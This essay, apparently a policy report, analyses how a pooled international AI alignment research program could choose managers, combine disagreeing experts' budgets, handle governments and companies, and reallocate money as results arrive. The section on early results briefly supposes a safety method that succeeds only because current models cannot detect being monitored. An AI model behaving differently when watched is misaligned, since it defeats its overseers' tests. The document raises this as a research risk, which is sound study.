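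Their concern is the American economy, but it applies to alignment too. A method that makes AI safe does little good if the leading companies don't use it, and some of the more promising techniques would raise their costs or reduce performance. DARPA has trouble getting its results adopted even though it belongs to the department that buys its technology. In 2024, its Information Innovation Office said that getting a result into use takes so much effort that only one or two programs can be expected to manage it (DARPA). ARPA-E assigns each project an adviser on reaching the market. Young companies found this useful, according to the National Academies, but more experienced ones got little from it. An alignment manager would need close contacts at the companies that train the largest models, and probably their agreement to try a method before the program pays to develop it fully.

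Favoritism is a more obvious danger. In the 1960s and 1970s, DARPA's managers often invited proposals directly from researchers. According to the Good Science Project, a nonprofit that studies research funding, later laws made this harder by requiring agencies to advertise any purchase above $10,000 and wait 30 days for bids. When DARPA was building the network that became the internet, its manager Robert Taylor chose a team he had helped bring together instead of Raytheon, a large contractor, because he thought the team was a better cultural fit. The choice looks inspired now, but it would look like favoritism if the network had failed, and an outsider at the time could hardly have told the difference.

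The risk is greater in alignment because the field is small. A manager will know most of the applicants, may have trained with some of them or argued with others, and may hope to work for one of them when the job ends. Short terms make that last problem worse. Azoulay and colleagues point out that short terms also weaken accountability, since a manager may have left years before anyone knows whether the program worked.

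### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI is the closest example of a single manager running an alignment program. It has a budget of £59 million, more than twice what the Alignment Project raised. Its first director, David Dalrymple, had spent years developing the idea behind it. A powerful AI system, held in a secure facility, would produce narrower applications, such as software for balancing a power grid, each with a mathematical guarantee that it was safe for its purpose. One part of the program would build the mathematical tools, another would develop the machine learning, and a third would test the results in industry.

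Dalrymple's vision shaped who got funded. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects on the underlying theory, and about nine of their titles use terms from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate to one another. Formal verification ranked low in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, so a program that followed experts' average ratings would probably have funded far less of this work. Supporters of the single-manager model say its main advantage is that one convinced person can back an idea that a panel would have marked down.

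The largest planned award was £18 million for a single nonprofit that would do all the machine learning. ARIA (2025) set aside £1 million for up to five teams to prepare proposals over three and a half months. The competition for the main award opened to everyone on June 25, 2025, with a deadline of October 1. The rules in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) allowed proposals of up to 50 pages, mostly about how the new organization would govern and protect itself. Applicants also had to find other funders who would promise at least £3.6 million if the application succeeded.

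ARIA called off the competition just before applications were due to close. Dalrymple explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, which ARIA published on November 28, 2025. Every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop, and that he would more likely than not choose no winner. He mentioned this to Nora Ammann, the program's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple says he had not thought of stopping so close to the deadline. They called the chief executive, who agreed.

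Few public funders could have moved that fast. ARIA avoided committing 31% of the program's budget to a plan that its director no longer believed in. An international committee might have taken months to reach the same decision, or made the award because it had promised to. The quick decision was hard on the applicants, who had written long proposals and lined up other funders for an award that ARIA never made.

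Dalrymple's forecast also seems to have been right, at least in part. By 2026, ARIA was describing AI agents that write software far faster than human engineers, while people's ability to check that software had not kept up. But much of the evidence he cited already existed when the competition opened in June. If ARIA had asked an outsider then whether commercial AI would soon make the award unnecessary, it might have saved the applicants a summer's work. ARIA's account mentions no outside review before the competition opened or when it closed.

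The rest of the program depended on the same view of the future. ARIA later also dropped the second phase of its industrial trials, because fast progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. One person's misjudgment of the pace of AI had therefore undermined two of the program's three parts. Such correlated failure is likely whenever one person designs every part of a portfolio, even if the program funds many teams.

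The money moved to a broader set of tools for proving that software and hardware do what their designers intend, with cybersecurity as the main application. One of Dalrymple's first ideas was a firewall with a mathematical proof that it works. Under a revised plan published in May 2026, ARIA now considers cybersecurity proposals every quarter, and the teams it funds will work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks what they build (ARIA). This fits the DARPA model better than the original plan did, because attackers can test a firewall this year, whereas nobody could yet test whether the secure facility would contain a very powerful AI.

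The new work is also further from alignment. ARIA says that its core mission is the same, and secure software would be valuable in a world with capable AI, but protecting power grids from hackers is a different problem from making an AI system act as people intend. ARIA answers to one government and could make that change on its own. In a pooled program, a country that had paid for alignment research might reasonably object if its money went to cybersecurity instead.

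By mid-2026 Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as the program's director, and Dalrymple had become its technical adviser. Work on the tools continued under the same contracts, so the change caused little disruption. But Ammann had helped run the program since before it began. Promoting a deputy protects continuity but gives up much of the fresh thinking that fixed terms are supposed to bring.

### Appointing managers who disagree

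A pooled program could keep the speed and depend less on one forecast by appointing several managers with different views. If each manager backs only a favorite agenda, appointing one without knowing whose favorite is best is like picking one agenda at random. In the earlier example, that did much worse than an equal split. Appointing three managers with different favorites is like the equal split. The gain comes from their disagreement, since three managers with the same favorite would be no better than one.

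Ordinary recruitment may not produce that disagreement. ARPA-E finds its directors mainly through current and former directors, who suggest people they know, and 29 of the 32 directors the National Academies studied were men. In a field as small as alignment, this method would probably produce managers who share a social circle and make similar forecasts. The program could instead advertise openly and ask every finalist to answer the same questions in writing, including how likely it is that today's methods will be enough, when AI will outperform people at most jobs, and what result would make them abandon their agenda. Among candidates who are good enough, it should prefer a group whose answers differ.

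A new charity platform separates the people who judge projects from the people who pay for them. One of its evaluators explains in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that each evaluator ranks the applicants, funders choose which evaluators' rankings to follow, and evaluators receive 2% of the money given on their advice. A pooled program could likewise publish its managers' views, so that governments could see whose judgment they were backing. But it should pay managers a salary, because a percentage would reward them for pleasing donors.

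Having several managers requires a fairly large budget. The Alignment Project's whole fund would pay for only one program of the size typical at ARPA-E, and six such programs would cost about $180 million. Each manager would also be a senior researcher who had stopped doing research and supervising others, in a field that is short of senior researchers. A fund the size of the Alignment Project's might do better with two or three part-time managers, each responsible for a few million pounds.

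Managers' terms should overlap. With six managers on three-year terms, two could leave each year, and the four who stayed would remember why the program had made its recent decisions. Three years seems too short for theoretical work, however. Research by Manso (2011), cited by the National Academies, suggests that people explore new ideas only if their funder tolerates failure and gives them a long time. The program could offer each manager one renewal and let people outside the manager's field decide whether to grant it.

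### Checks for a multinational body

The main difficulty for an international program would be supervising managers without doing their job for them. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the program manager model fails if managers are micromanaged. If ten governments have to approve every project, the manager only administers a committee's decisions. Governments could instead approve the program's purpose, budget and chief executive, and leave projects to the managers and that executive. ARIA needed only its chief executive's agreement to stop its competition.

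Larger changes should need wider consent. A manager could stop a project or cancel a competition alone, but the money saved would go back to the pool unless the manager spent it on the same agenda. Under that rule, Dalrymple could have canceled the £18 million award just as quickly, but ARIA's move into cybersecurity would have needed a vote.

Managers should not represent the countries that pay for the program. Rivalry between the Army, Navy and Air Force was one reason for creating DARPA, and after early criticism the agency avoided hiring managers from the services. An alignment program that reserved posts for each member state, or borrowed officials who would return to their own governments, would invite the same kind of rivalry. The program should hire managers for their expertise and on its own contracts.

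Rules on conflicts of interest are easier to copy. When an ARPA-E director has a conflict over a proposal, another director handles the review and manages the project if it is funded. ARIA requires directors and reviewers to withdraw from decisions about anyone with whom they have a real or apparent conflict. In alignment, the rule should also cover future employers, for example by barring managers from joining an organization they funded for a year after they leave the program.

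The program should still collect outside reviews and let managers overrule them, as ARPA-E does. A manager who funds a low-scoring proposal or rejects a high-scoring one would write a short explanation at the time. This takes a few minutes and would help others tell independent judgment from favoritism. Once a year, the program should also ask someone with no stake in the agenda to argue for stopping it. Even Dalrymple, who had the authority to cancel his competition and doubted it would produce a winner, needed a colleague to suggest cancelling it.

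The program should set out the grounds for dismissing a manager before anyone takes the job. These should include hiding a conflict of interest, misusing researchers' unpublished ideas, and spending money outside the agreed purpose. They should not include failed projects, because managers who can be dismissed for a failure will choose safe projects, which the program could get from an ordinary review panel.

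A large enough program could also run the comparison that Goldstein and Kearney could not. In each round, it would fund a few randomly chosen proposals that reviewers had scored highly but the manager had rejected. Experts who didn't know how each project had been selected would later judge all the results. If they rated each project simply as a success or a failure, the program would need about 175 projects in each group to reliably detect a difference of 15 percentage points. No single manager will fund that many in one term, so the program would have to pool results across managers over several years. It would therefore learn whether its managers as a group chose better than its reviewers before it learned which managers were good.

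## How should disagreeing experts and governments share one budget?

A pooled program will have experts who want to spend the same money differently, whether it relies on reviewers, surveys or several program managers. The governments and companies that pay will also have preferences. Averaging these opinions is the simplest way to combine them, but it can miss the best mix of agendas.

### Why averaging misleads

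Suppose alignment experts are split into two camps that are equally likely to be right. One camp thinks agenda A has a 40% chance of success and agenda B has a 5% chance. The other camp reverses those numbers. Both give agenda C a 25% chance, and the program can fund two of the three.

On average, A and B each have a 22.5% chance of success and C has 25%, so a program that picks the highest averages will fund C and either A or B. To find each pair's chance of success, the program should calculate it assuming each camp is right in turn, treating the agendas as independent within each case, and then average the results.

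| Pair | If A's supporters are right | If B's supporters are right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 − 0.6 × 0.95 = 43% | 1 − 0.95 × 0.6 = 43% | 43% |
| A and C | 1 − 0.6 × 0.75 = 55% | 1 − 0.95 × 0.75 = 28.75% | 41.9% |
| B and C | 1 − 0.95 × 0.75 = 28.75% | 1 − 0.6 × 0.75 = 55% | 41.9% |

The best pair of agendas, A and B, excludes the agenda with the highest average chance of success. A and B complement each other because one of them has a 40% chance whichever camp is right. A program that averages the camps' estimates first loses this information. It treats A and B as independent 22.5% chances and calculates a 39.9% chance that at least one succeeds.

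With several camps, let *wₖ* be the probability that camp *k* is right and *pᵢₖ* the chance it gives agenda *i*. The program should choose the set of agendas that maximizes

*P* = ∑*wₖ*[1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢₖ*)]

The advantage in this example is only 1.1 percentage points, and it depends on the camps being about equally credible. If the program thinks A's supporters are more than 54% likely to be right, it should fund A and C. If it can afford only one agenda, it should choose C, the same choice it would make using the averages. The formula also requires probabilities that alignment experts have no proven ability to estimate, while other rules require less from them.

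### Backing champions

A program could fund any agenda that has a champion, meaning an expert who rates it very highly when others do not. In the example, it would fund A and B. Some foundations give reviewers a "golden ticket", which guarantees funding for one application even if everyone else dislikes it.

Many scientists would give at least some weight to disagreement among reviewers, counting it in a project's favor. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) ran experiments with 563 biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants. In one, 313 of them ranked real project descriptions in groups of four, with 30 invented review scores for each project. The researchers were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a project if its average score was one standard deviation higher, and 1.8 percentage points more likely if the variance of its scores was one standard deviation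 higher. They would accept an average score 0.1 points lower, on a nine-point scale, in exchange for one more unit of variance.

This preference was strongest for projects close to a researcher's own work and almost absent for distant ones. In the other experiment, 250 researchers chose four projects out of ten and then had to drop one because of a budget cut. They tended to drop a project that reviewers disagreed about. When Carson and colleagues applied the scientists' preferences to four sets of review scores, about 5% of funding decisions changed. The figure was 10% when they used the preferences of those who knew the subject best.

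Two opposed camps of reviewers would split a project's scores into two clusters. The scientists did not seem to favor such projects, although that estimate is imprecise. The study measured what scientists would like to fund, so it can't show that disputed projects turn out better. ARPA-E's directors gave some extra weight to enthusiastic reviewers, but their projects' results were too uncertain to show whether this led to better outcomes.

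The results of champion rules also depend on how many people review each agenda. If ratings vary randomly around an agenda's true quality, the highest of three ratings will be about 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, and the highest of twelve about 1.6. Every agenda therefore needs the same number of reviewers, so that none gains an advantage from being reviewed more.

### Giving each camp its own money

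The program could instead divide the budget between the camps and let each spend its share. In the example, one camp would fund A and the other B, and nobody would have to estimate how likely each camp was to be right.

Asking each camp how it would spend the whole budget gives a different result. A's supporters would choose A and C, a combination they think has a 55% chance of success, and B's supporters would choose B and C. Averaging the two plans gives half the money to C and a quarter each to A and B. If halving an agenda's money halves its chance of success, that budget has a 41.5% chance of success, which is worse than letting each camp fund its favorite.

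The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn to make, has tried something similar. Since 2024, according to its *S-Process Tracks*, it has had a main group of evaluators and separate groups for applications about fairness and about freedom. In the 2025 round, evaluators funded so many applications outside their own track that the fund called the distinction less meaningful.

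### The S-process

The fund's evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, don't simply score applications. They say how much they would value each further dollar for each applicant. The S-process, short for "simulation process", then turns those answers into grants:

1. Recommenders study the applications and declare conflicts of interest.
2. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing the value of the next dollar at every level of funding. The curve can stay flat or fall, but never rise.
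3. An algorithm gives the recommenders turns. On each turn it assigns a small sum to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most, taking into account what the applicant has already received from others.
4. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves, and the algorithm runs again.
5. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders themselves, which determine how much money each one directs, and can adjust the final grants.

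The example below has two recommenders and the same three agendas. The numbers show how much each recommender values successive grants of $1 million.

| | First $1 million | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender 1 on A | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Recommender 1 on B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommender 1 on C | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recommender 2 on A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommender 2 on B | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Recommender 2 on C | 5 | 4 | 1 |

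With $4 million, each recommender gets two turns. Recommender 1 gives $2 million to A, Recommender 2 gives $2 million to B, and C gets nothing. If the program averaged the curves instead, C's first million would be worth 5 and its second 4, while the first million for either A or B would be worth 4.5, so C would get $2 million and A and B would get $1 million each.

With $6 million, both methods give each agenda $2 million. The choice of method matters most when money is scarce. Mowshowitz (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, recalls that as a recommender in 2021 he could fund everything he thought worth funding, but that by 2024 there were more than twice as many applications and they were consistently better.

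The S-process works partly as a champion rule. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the system generally favors projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over projects that every recommender is excited to fund. The fund also includes a simulated recommender whose curves are the average of everyone else's. This simulated recommender accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025, or about 10%.

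The funder's judgment strongly affects how much money each group of experts directs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that the three recommenders in the freedom track directed $13.99 million and the three in the fairness track $1.8 million, although the fund had expected $2–4 million for each track. One donor can decide to trust one group with nearly eight times as much money as another, but ten governments would need a shared rule for deciding this.

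The curves also help with planning because they show where more money would go. After the 2025 round, the fund ran the algorithm again with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have received another $220,000 in the smaller simulation and $1.21 million in the larger, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). A pooled program could run similar simulations for a government considering a larger contribution.

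There is little evidence on whether these grants do more good than grants chosen by another method would. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender from the 2026 round guesses that the grants achieve more than half the value a better system could get from the same budget. This critic likes the basic idea but not the implementation. Decisions take five months, and some recommenders drew curves that did not match their views. One person's curves initially implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million well, though another recommender, who thinks the example is about him, says the figure made more sense in context. The fund's staff corrected several details in reply, noting that recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50.

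Reading 50 long applications and drawing a curve for each is a lot of work. A program using this method for six or eight agendas would need far fewer curves, so it could spend time checking that the experts understood what their curves implied.

### Experts who exaggerate

Setting the budget by averaging experts' proposals gives each expert a reason to exaggerate. Suppose three experts are dividing a budget between agendas A and B, and they think A should get 60%, 30% and 30%. The average is 40%. If the first expert asks for 100% instead, the average rises to 53%, much closer to the 60% that expert wants.

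Researchers have designed voting rules that remove this incentive. In one such rule, the program adds four imaginary votes, at 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, and takes the median of all seven votes. A then gets 33% whether the first expert asks for 60% or 100%. With more than two agendas, the imaginary votes move together until the medians add up to 100%. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) proves that under any rule in this family, voters can't bring the result closer to their ideal budget by misreporting it.

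A rule that removes the incentive to lie can move the budget away from the experts' honest average, as it does here by giving A 33% instead of 40%. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) measures how far a whole budget can end up from the average under such rules, and *Project-Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Budget Aggregation* (2023) does the same for each project's share. The guarantee against lying also assumes that experts want the overall budget to be close to their ideal, counting every agenda equally. An expert who cares about only one agenda may still gain by lying. Honest answers also don't guarantee a good budget. If the two camps in the first example truthfully submitted their ideal budgets, this rule would still give half the money to C.

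Champion rules are easier to manipulate, since an expert can call a favorite agenda outstanding without giving anything up. A program can change that by giving each expert a single golden ticket, so that using it on one agenda means not using it on another. Rewarding variance would also make exaggeration more effective. With the weights that Carson and colleagues estimated, raising a score that is already two points above the average helps a project 1.4 times as much as it would under plain averaging. But a hostile reviewer who lowers a score that is already five points below the average does no further harm to the project.

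In the S-process, recommenders can gain by leaving popular grants to others. Suppose both recommenders in the example value the first $1 million for a new agenda, D, at 9 and any further money for D at zero. If they have $4 million to allocate and submit honest curves, Recommender 1 funds D and then gives $1 million to A, while Recommender 2 gives $2 million to B. If Recommender 1 pretends that D is worthless, Recommender 2 funds D instead, so A gets $2 million and B only $1 million.

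Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process, discussed this kind of gaming in a 2026 interview with Austin Chen. His remedy is for the funder to decide last, after seeing everyone's curves and reasoning, and to give less money to recommenders who seem to be gaming the system. An independent chair could do this in a pooled program. Publishing the curves afterwards would also help, because colleagues could ask why an expert had suddenly lost interest in D.

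### Experts who rate their own field

The people who know most about an agenda usually work on it, so they stand to gain if it gets more money. Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers scored proposals close to their own expertise more harshly, but those reviewers were not dividing money between their field and someone else's. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, nearly every expert gave a high rating to at least one area they knew. If that was partly loyalty, averaging the ratings would favor the agendas with the most partial raters. A champion rule, which funds an agenda if one expert strongly backs it, would be worse, because almost every agenda employs someone who believes in it.

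Excluding everyone with a connection to an applicant would leave few qualified people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund instead excludes recommenders from particular decisions. In 2025, two of the six recommenders in its main track, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had applied for funding. About 97% of the institute's $1.6 million came from recommenders in the freedom track. An organization can therefore still get funded under a rule against funding one's own employer, if someone else is enthusiastic about it.

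Employment is too narrow a test for conflicts of interest when judging whole agendas, because an interpretability researcher benefits when the field grows even if the money goes to another laboratory. The program could let specialists explain their agenda and answer questions, but count only other people's opinions when setting its share. An agenda's champion would also have to come from outside it. Outsiders know less, and two groups might agree to support each other, so the program should compare outsiders' ratings with insiders'. If only an agenda's own researchers rate it highly, outsiders may misunderstand it or it may be bad, and it would be worth asking an independent team to find out which.

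### Camps of different sizes

Suppose nine experts are in the camp that favors A and three are in the camp that favors B. Averaging all twelve experts' estimates gives A a 31% chance of success, C 25% and B 14%, so the program would fund A and C. That is the correct choice if the larger camp really is 75% likely to be right, because A and C together then have a 48.4% chance of success, compared with 43% for A and B.

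The size of a camp may be weak evidence that it is right, however. Iterative alignment employs the most people largely because AI companies pay for it, and people seldom choose a career in an agenda they think is hopeless. Counting supporters would then favor the agendas that have already received the most money. A program that wanted to count them anyway should at least ask people from neighboring fields, whose jobs don't depend on the answer.

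Giving every camp an equal share has the opposite weakness. If the nine experts split into two groups with slightly different names, they would get two thirds of the money instead of half. The program could make such splitting harder by fixing the questions that define a camp, such as how difficult alignment will be, before anyone knows that money depends on the answers. It could also guarantee a minimum share to any position that a few well-qualified people hold, and divide the rest by whichever rule it prefers. This would protect a minority without anyone having to decide that three people are as likely to be right as nine.

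### Governments that want their money back

Governments also care where the money goes, because they have to justify it to their taxpayers. The European Space Agency (ESA) addresses this with a rule called geographic return. Each country's return coefficient is its share of the agency's contracts, weighted for how technologically interesting the work is, divided by its share of the contributions. A country that pays 10% and wins 8% of the contracts has a coefficient of 0.8. The ideal is 1, and under the agency's founding convention, the minimum cannot be set below 0.8. The rule raises costs when the best supplier is in a country that has already received its share, but it seems to help keep governments paying. In November 2025 they promised ESA a record €22.1 billion over three years.

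The European Union covers about 45% of the construction costs of ITER, the fusion project in France, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States cover about 9% each. Members contribute roughly nine tenths of this as finished parts and buildings instead of cash, so each can spend its money on its own industry and learn how to make the components. Europe is making five of the nine sections of the reactor's main vessel, and South Korea is making four. But parts from several countries are harder to fit together. In 2022, ITER reported that the edges of some vessel sections were too uneven to weld as planned and would need long repairs.

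A fair-return rule would do more harm in alignment if it decided which agendas got money. In the earlier example with 12 teams and three independent agendas, suppose a country pays half the budget, has researchers only on the least promising agenda, and demands its full share. The program then has to put six teams on that agenda, and its best division, 4-2-6, has a 44.3% chance of success, compared with 48.5% for 6-4-2. But if the country would otherwise refuse to join, accepting the demand would be better than losing the member, because the program would have only six teams without it and its best chance would be 34.1%.

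Giving the country something else would be better still. Most of the budget that Juijn and colleagues drew up is for computing. Few countries can make the chips, but members could compete to build and run the data centers. They could also receive training places for young researchers, who would be free to work on any agenda.

### Committees of scientists

CERN, the physics laboratory, gives governments less influence over the science. Each of its 25 member states has one vote on the governing council, even though Germany pays about a fifth of the budget. The council takes advice from a scientific policy committee whose members serve as individual scientists, not national delegates. Physicists who want to run an experiment apply to the specialist committee that covers the accelerator they hope to use. That committee examines the design and advises a research board, which is chaired by the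 laboratory's director-general and decides whether to approve the experiment.

National interests affect CERN's decisions mainly when it buys equipment. A company from a country that has won too few contracts may get the chance to match the lowest offer if its own bid is within 20% of it. A country can therefore win an order for magnets without affecting which experiment uses them. ESA separates these decisions in a similar way in its science program, where committees of scientists recommend missions on merit and geographic return affects who builds them.

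The program can copy CERN's use of committee members who don't speak for governments, but copying CERN's committees would not settle the disagreement between alignment agendas. Physicists largely agree about what would count as a discovery, and many experiments can share one accelerator. An alignment committee would contain the same rival camps as the field, so it would still need one of the rules above.

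In early 2025, CFG, the think tank behind Juijn and colleagues' budget, published the most detailed governance plan for an international AI laboratory. *Building CERN for AI* proposes a board of member-country representatives to guard the institution's mission. Two independent expert boards would review the institution's work in public. The Mission Alignment board would compare that work with the institution's goals and values, and the other would cover scaling and deployment. Both boards would only advise, and the member countries would keep ultimate control. Program directors would have extensive freedom to run their research, as at DARPA. The first members would come from the European Union and the wider European Economic Area, along with partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada.

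Public advice makes it harder for governments to ignore the experts, though they still can. That may be unavoidable when governments are paying tens of billions of euros. But this institution is also meant to help European industry, so a minister could vote to move chips from a slow theoretical agenda to a profitable one and claim to be following the mission. A pooled alignment program could reduce this risk by having a single purpose and by requiring governments to publish their reasons whenever they overrule the experts on how much an agenda gets.

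### Companies with three roles

AI companies are the most difficult members. Several already back the Alignment Project, and CFG's plan counts on private partners for part of its core funding. These companies also supply computing power and access to the most capable models, and the results of the research will affect them. They have good reasons to want alignment research to succeed, since unsafe products are bad for business. But they also have reasons to prefer agendas that fit their current training methods, and to dislike research that might show their models are unsafe to sell or that a rival design is better.

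A company can influence the program without voting on grants. CFG's plan, for example, would let industry fund particular programs, and companies would presumably pick the ones they liked. The program can partly offset these choices by moving its own money. Suppose it planned to spend £20 million each on interpretability and formal verification, and a company gives £10 million for interpretability only. The program can move £5 million of its own money from interpretability to verification, so that each gets £25 million. This stops working once the company's gift is larger than the total amount the program wants interpretability to have, so the program should refuse restricted gifts above that amount.

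Computing power is harder to offset. A company may value its contribution at the price it charges customers, even though providing unused chips costs it much less. It may also offer only its own chips and software, which are of little benefit to an agenda that needs different equipment. If contributions determine votes or seats, the program should value donated computing at what it would have paid for the capacity it needs. It should also keep enough cash to buy computing elsewhere, so that no single supplier can stop an agenda.

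Access to models gives companies the most power, because nobody else can supply it. A company could withdraw access after an embarrassing result, or insist on approving papers before publication. The program should settle the terms of access and publication before it accepts any money from the company. The company could have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to check a paper for security risks and trade secrets, but no right to stop publication because of the findings. Access should last until the research is finished, even if the company stops paying.

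Company researchers should advise the program, since many of the people who understand the largest models work for the companies that built them. They could say whether an experiment is technically possible and how much computing it would need. They should not vote on an agenda's share of the budget if their employer would gain from the decision, which would be the case for most agendas.

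## How should people and compute move as results come in?

A pooled program will set its first budget knowing little about its agendas, but it can change that budget later. Funding an agenda also helps show whether to continue it. Statisticians call this kind of repeated choice a bandit problem, after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds. Each pull is a chance to win and reveals a little about that machine's odds, so the gambler has to balance trying all the machines against playing the one that looks best so far.

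An alignment program mainly needs to end up with a method that works, so successes along the way matter less to it than winnings do to a gambler. It can afford to spend money on bad agendas if that helps it find a good one. Nelson's advice to build several prototypes while they are cheap follows the same logic.

### Dropping half at a time

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied a version of this problem in which each option's results eventually settle down, but nobody knows how soon. They wanted to choose the settings for training a machine learning system without running every candidate to the end. They used an algorithm called successive halving, which Karnin and colleagues had published in 2013:

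1. Divide the budget equally between rounds.
2. In each round, divide the money equally among the remaining options.
3. Compare the results so far and drop the worse half.
4. Repeat until one option is left.

With *n* options and a budget *B*, there are log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up. The budget is split equally among the rounds, and each round's share is split equally among the options left, so each option in a round with *m* options gets *B* / (*m* log₂ *n*). A program with eight agendas and 24 units of money would have three rounds of 8 units each.

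| Round | Agendas | Units for each | Total so far for each | Agendas dropped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 |

The two finalists get 7 units each, compared with 3 under an equal split, and the four agendas dropped first get only 1 each. In Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiments, the algorithm typically matched the accuracy of standard methods about ten times faster.

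Whether it would help an alignment program depends on how well early results predict later ones. Suppose exactly one of the eight agendas rests on a sound idea, and the program doesn't know which. On the curve used in the earlier examples, the chance that *x* units are enough to make a sound idea work is 1 − e^(−*x*/4), which is 22% for 1 unit, 53% for 3 and 83% for 7. If the sound agenda has a chance *q* of surviving each of the first two cuts, the program's chance of success is

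*P* = (1 − *q*) × 22% + *q*(1 − *q*) × 53% + *q*² × 83%

An equal split gives 53% regardless of *q*. Halving does better only if *q* is above about 62%. Cutting agendas at random would give the sound one a 50% chance of surviving each cut, so halving is worth using only if early results are at least moderately informative.

### When early results mislead

Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that if nobody knows how fast results settle, nobody can ever be certain that an option is the best or rule it out. This uncertainty is more serious when an option is an agenda that the program may be unable to restart than when it is a group of settings and a mistake wastes some computing time.

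Theoretical work is the most likely to be cut too early. A team that tests models for dangerous behavior can find something in a month, while learning theorists may need years to prove anything useful. If the sound agenda starts slowly, with a 30% chance of surviving the first cut and an 80% chance of surviving the second, halving keeps it through both cuts only 24% of the time.

Early results can also mislead the program if success on today's models doesn't carry over to stronger ones. A method that works only because current models can't detect when they are being monitored would produce excellent early results. The program would keep funding it and drop agendas that looked worse at first but would have worked on stronger models. Collecting more data on today's models would only make the program more confident in the wrong choice.

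The algorithm also assumes that results don't depend on how the program uses them. That is true of machine settings, but researchers respond to deadlines. A team that might lose its funding in March will choose projects that produce something by February, even if a slower project would be more informative.

### Protecting the losers

A guaranteed minimum for every agenda makes a mistaken cut less harmful. Suppose each of the eight agendas gets half a unit in every round, and the other 4 units per round follow the halving rule. The finalists then get 5 units each, the two agendas that lose the second cut get 3 each, and the four that lose the first cut get 2 each. The table shows the chance of success under each plan.

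| Sound agenda's chance of surviving the two cuts | Equal split | Halving | Halving with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% (results say nothing) | 53% | 45% | 51% |
| 80%, 80% (results are fairly informative) | 53% | 66% | 62% |
| 30%, 80% (slow start) | 53% | 38% | 48% |

With the minimum, the program does about 4 percentage points worse when early results are informative and about 6 or 9 points better when they aren't. A program that doesn't know how informative its results are should probably keep the minimum. The minimum also keeps a team together, so the program could bring an agenda back if a later result changed its prospects. However, a minimum too small to pay for serious work would be wasted, and the program would then do better to close the agenda.

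### Stopping rules

The program should decide, before seeing any results, what would count against an agenda. For interpretability, it could plant an aim in each of 20 models and agree that the agenda drops to its minimum share if the team finds five or fewer of the aims. A method with a 50% chance of finding each aim would have about a 2% chance of failing this test, and a method with a 10% chance of finding each aim would have about a 1% chance of passing.

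Repeating the test makes a mistake more likely. If the program repeats the test with 20 new models every year for four years and cuts the agenda at the first failure, the chance of wrongly cutting the better method rises to about 8%. The rule should therefore specify the number of tests.

Other agendas need different rules. A test of debate might be whether judges answer hard questions more accurately after hearing two models argue than after hearing one. Learning theorists could predict how training on new data will change a model's behavior, and the program could check the prediction two or three years later. Where no such test exists, the program can set a review date and name the people who will judge the work, but it should admit that it is relying on their judgment.

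An outside team should check any result that would decide a large cut or increase. The team should get the same question but choose its own method, since copying the original experiment could repeat its errors. Astronomers in the Event Horizon Telescope project did something like this with their pictures of a black hole. Four teams worked separately, using different methods, and compared their images only at the end.

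### Sharing results without switching together

The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in 2010 that sharing results quickly, which seems an obvious advantage of a pooled program, can lead a community to settle too early on a wrong view. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) describes his model and tests it under other conditions. In the model, each researcher chooses between two methods, which succeed 50% and 50.1% of the time. In every round, researchers run 1,000 trials of the method they currently think is better, then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from.

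If every researcher hears from every other, a run of bad luck with the better method can persuade the whole group to give it up, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If the researchers form a ring and hear only from their two neighbors, some usually keep trying the better method for longer. Zollman found that such groups took longer to agree but were more often right. Stubborn researchers had a similar effect, although groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree.

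Rosenstock and colleagues found that a ring helps only when the problem is hard. With six researchers, the benefit was about two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and practically zero at 53% or more. The benefit was larger when there were few researchers and each collected little data. They conclude that reducing communication is bad advice, because a real community can seldom tell which situation it is in and there are better ways to encourage exploration.

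Alignment could well be one of the hard cases, because few people work on most agendas and their results are often ambiguous. In Zollman's model, the damage occurs because researchers always use the method they currently prefer, so they all switch together. A pooled program can avoid this by paying one group to continue with the unpopular method, while still publishing every result. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many arrangements known to help groups solve problems work in the same way, by preserving a variety of solutions for a time.

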